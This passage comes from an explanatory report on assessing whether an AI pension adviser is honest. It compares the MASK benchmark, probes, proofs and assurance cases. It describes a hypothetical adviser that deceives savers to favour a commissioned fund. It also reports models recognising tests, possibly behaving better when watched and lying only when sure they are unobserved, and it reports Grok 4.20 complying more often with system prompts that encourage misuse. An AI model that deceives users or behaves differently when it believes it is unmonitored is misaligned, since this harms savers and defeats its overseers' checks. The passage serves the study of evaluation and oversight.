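MASK treats what an adviser says when nobody pressures it as the adviser's belief. If training has rewarded sales of B for long enough, the adviser may recommend B under any conditions, and its two answers will match, so MASK will count it as honest. The consistency checks don't help, because an adviser that always favours B is consistent. The accuracy score would expose the problem if the adviser got a fee wrong, but not if it overvalued the office buildings. Ren and colleagues can point out that models trained with more computing power give more consistent answers, and that GPT-4o's own reports mostly agreed with the labels. This is good evidence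 that the lies MASK finds are usually real, but weaker evidence that an adviser which passes is honest.

Another objection is that a model given a sales role may be acting rather than lying. MASK tries to prevent this by leaving out obvious fiction and using scenarios in which somebody could plausibly use the reply to deceive. xAI's "rectified" version goes further and doesn't count a reply as a lie when the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. That seems fair when the user asked for a story, but it doesn't excuse the pension adviser, because the operator assigned the role and the saver can't see the system prompt. Developers could settle much of this dispute by publishing results under both rules.

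xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may lie less than Grok 4 because it follows instructions better. But xAI also reports that, as a side effect of better obedience to system prompts, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases when a system prompt encouraged misuse, compared with 16% for Grok 4. An adviser that is honest because its prompt asks for honesty will probably be less honest after the operator edits the prompt.

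The most serious objection to behavioural tests is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, much as the software in Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Opus 5 pairs of records, one from real use and one synthetic, and asked which was real. Anthropic's system card reports that Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, 72% for Opus 4.7 and the 50% expected from guessing.

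Models mention being tested much less often than they can detect it. In the institute's own scenarios, Opus 5 said that it might be in a test 9.8% of the time when nobody had raised the subject. xAI reports a similar 9% for Grok 4.20 and warns that a model may notice a test without saying so. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic as finding that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't mention it. Measurements of what models say can also conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8*, also by thezvi, notes that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 spoke of being tested more often than its recent predecessors, while a standard auditing tool indicated the opposite.

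A model that can spot a test when asked may not look for one unasked, or act on what it finds. The institute tested for sabotage of safety research, not for dishonest advice, and found very little sabotage. But it says it can't be confident that good results represent behaviour in real use, because models may act on their suspicions without saying so. If an adviser lies only when it is sure that nobody is testing it, the 3,000 clean answers place no limit on what it tells savers. More realistic tests help, and so does checking real conversations afterwards. Such checks are fairly easy for the pension adviser, because the operator can log every conversation and auditors can read a random sample of those in which the saver chose between A and B.

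### Six kinds of evidence compared

| Evidence | Object examined | Property established | Cases covered | Assumptions | What makes it lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Source code, configuration, system prompt | Reviewers found no slant | The paths they traced | Skilled readers and full disclosure | Edited code or prompt |
| Program proof | Ordinary code and its specification | For example, the commission table cannot change the ranking | Every input in the specification's range | The right specification, a sound checker, correct surrounding code | Edited code, or a new kind of charge |
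| Weight analysis | Weights and internal activity | Limits on certain outputs, or signs of a lie | A stated range of inputs, or lies like the labelled examples | For probes, correct labels and lies that look alike inside the model | New weights |
| Training theorem | Scoring rule or debate game | Honest or correct answers earn the best score | Questions that the rule can score correctly | Training comes close to the best score, and nothing else earns reward | A changed reward or training method |
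| Answer proof | The computation behind one reply | The named weights produced this reply from this prompt | That reply | Sound cryptography and proof software | Nothing, but the next reply needs its own proof |
| Behavioural test | Replies to chosen questions | The lie rate is probably below some bound | Questions drawn like the test's | A reliable judge, answers that reveal belief, the same behaviour outside tests | New weights, prompt, documents or savers |

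None of the methods in the table establishes honesty as section 1 defines it. The behavioural test comes closest to testing what savers care about, but its coverage is the least certain. The program proof has the best coverage of the property it checks, though that property is much narrower.

### An assurance case for the pension adviser

An assurance case works like the safety case for debate in section 7, but it can be used to argue for properties other than safety. The union and the federation might want to establish that the operator's commission leads the pension adviser to give false or misleading advice in fewer than one in a thousand conversations about the two funds. They could divide this into five claims.

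1. *The commission doesn't affect the ranking.* Ordinary code ranks the funds, and a noninterference proof covers that code. Reviewers read the numbers in the rule and ask the operator to justify any bonus, such as the 15 points for active management.
2. *Every saver sees correct fees and a notice about the commission.* The program shows both beside the ranking, after all the filters have run. A proof covers this code, and an automatic check rejects old fact sheets.
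3. *Nobody rewarded the model for selling B.* Auditors read the training code and the records of what earned reward. They also interview staff, because a payment such as the "marketing contribution" may appear in no file.
4. *The model's explanations rarely mislead.* Each side writes its own questions about the choice between A and B, 3,000 in all, and some of them move the commission to A. People mark the replies for omissions and misleading truths as well as lies. A probe helps them decide which real conversations to read later.
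5. *Savers get the adviser that the auditors examined.* Hashes in a public log and attestation support this, and an answer proof is available for any disputed reply.

The first two claims limit the damage if the fourth is false. A saver who reads an explanation that unfairly favours B still sees a correct ranking, both fees and the notice. The fifth claim keeps the other four relevant.

The claims could fail together, so it would be a mistake to give each one a probability of failure and multiply them. The same operator supplies the code, the training records and the documents, and if it hides one thing it may well hide others. A reward for selling B that the auditors missed in step 3 could also produce an adviser that sounds sincere in step 4.

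Only the fourth claim rests on judgement, because somebody has to decide when a true explanation misleads. Suppose the readers find no false statements, but 40 of the 3,000 replies mention B's good three-year record without mentioning the charge for leaving B. The union's readers count these as misleading, a rate of 1.3%. The federation's readers think the record is relevant and savers can look up the charge, so they count none, which gives an upper bound on the rate of 0.1%. The adviser fails by the union's judgement but passes by the federation's, and no proof about the code or the weights would settle which is right.

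The two sides could narrow their disagreement by showing ordinary savers the 40 replies, the ranking and the notice, then asking which fund would cost them more over 20 years. If nearly everyone answers correctly, the union's complaint will be much weaker. If a third of them say A, the federation will find it hard to call the replies harmless. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how many wrong answers would be too many.
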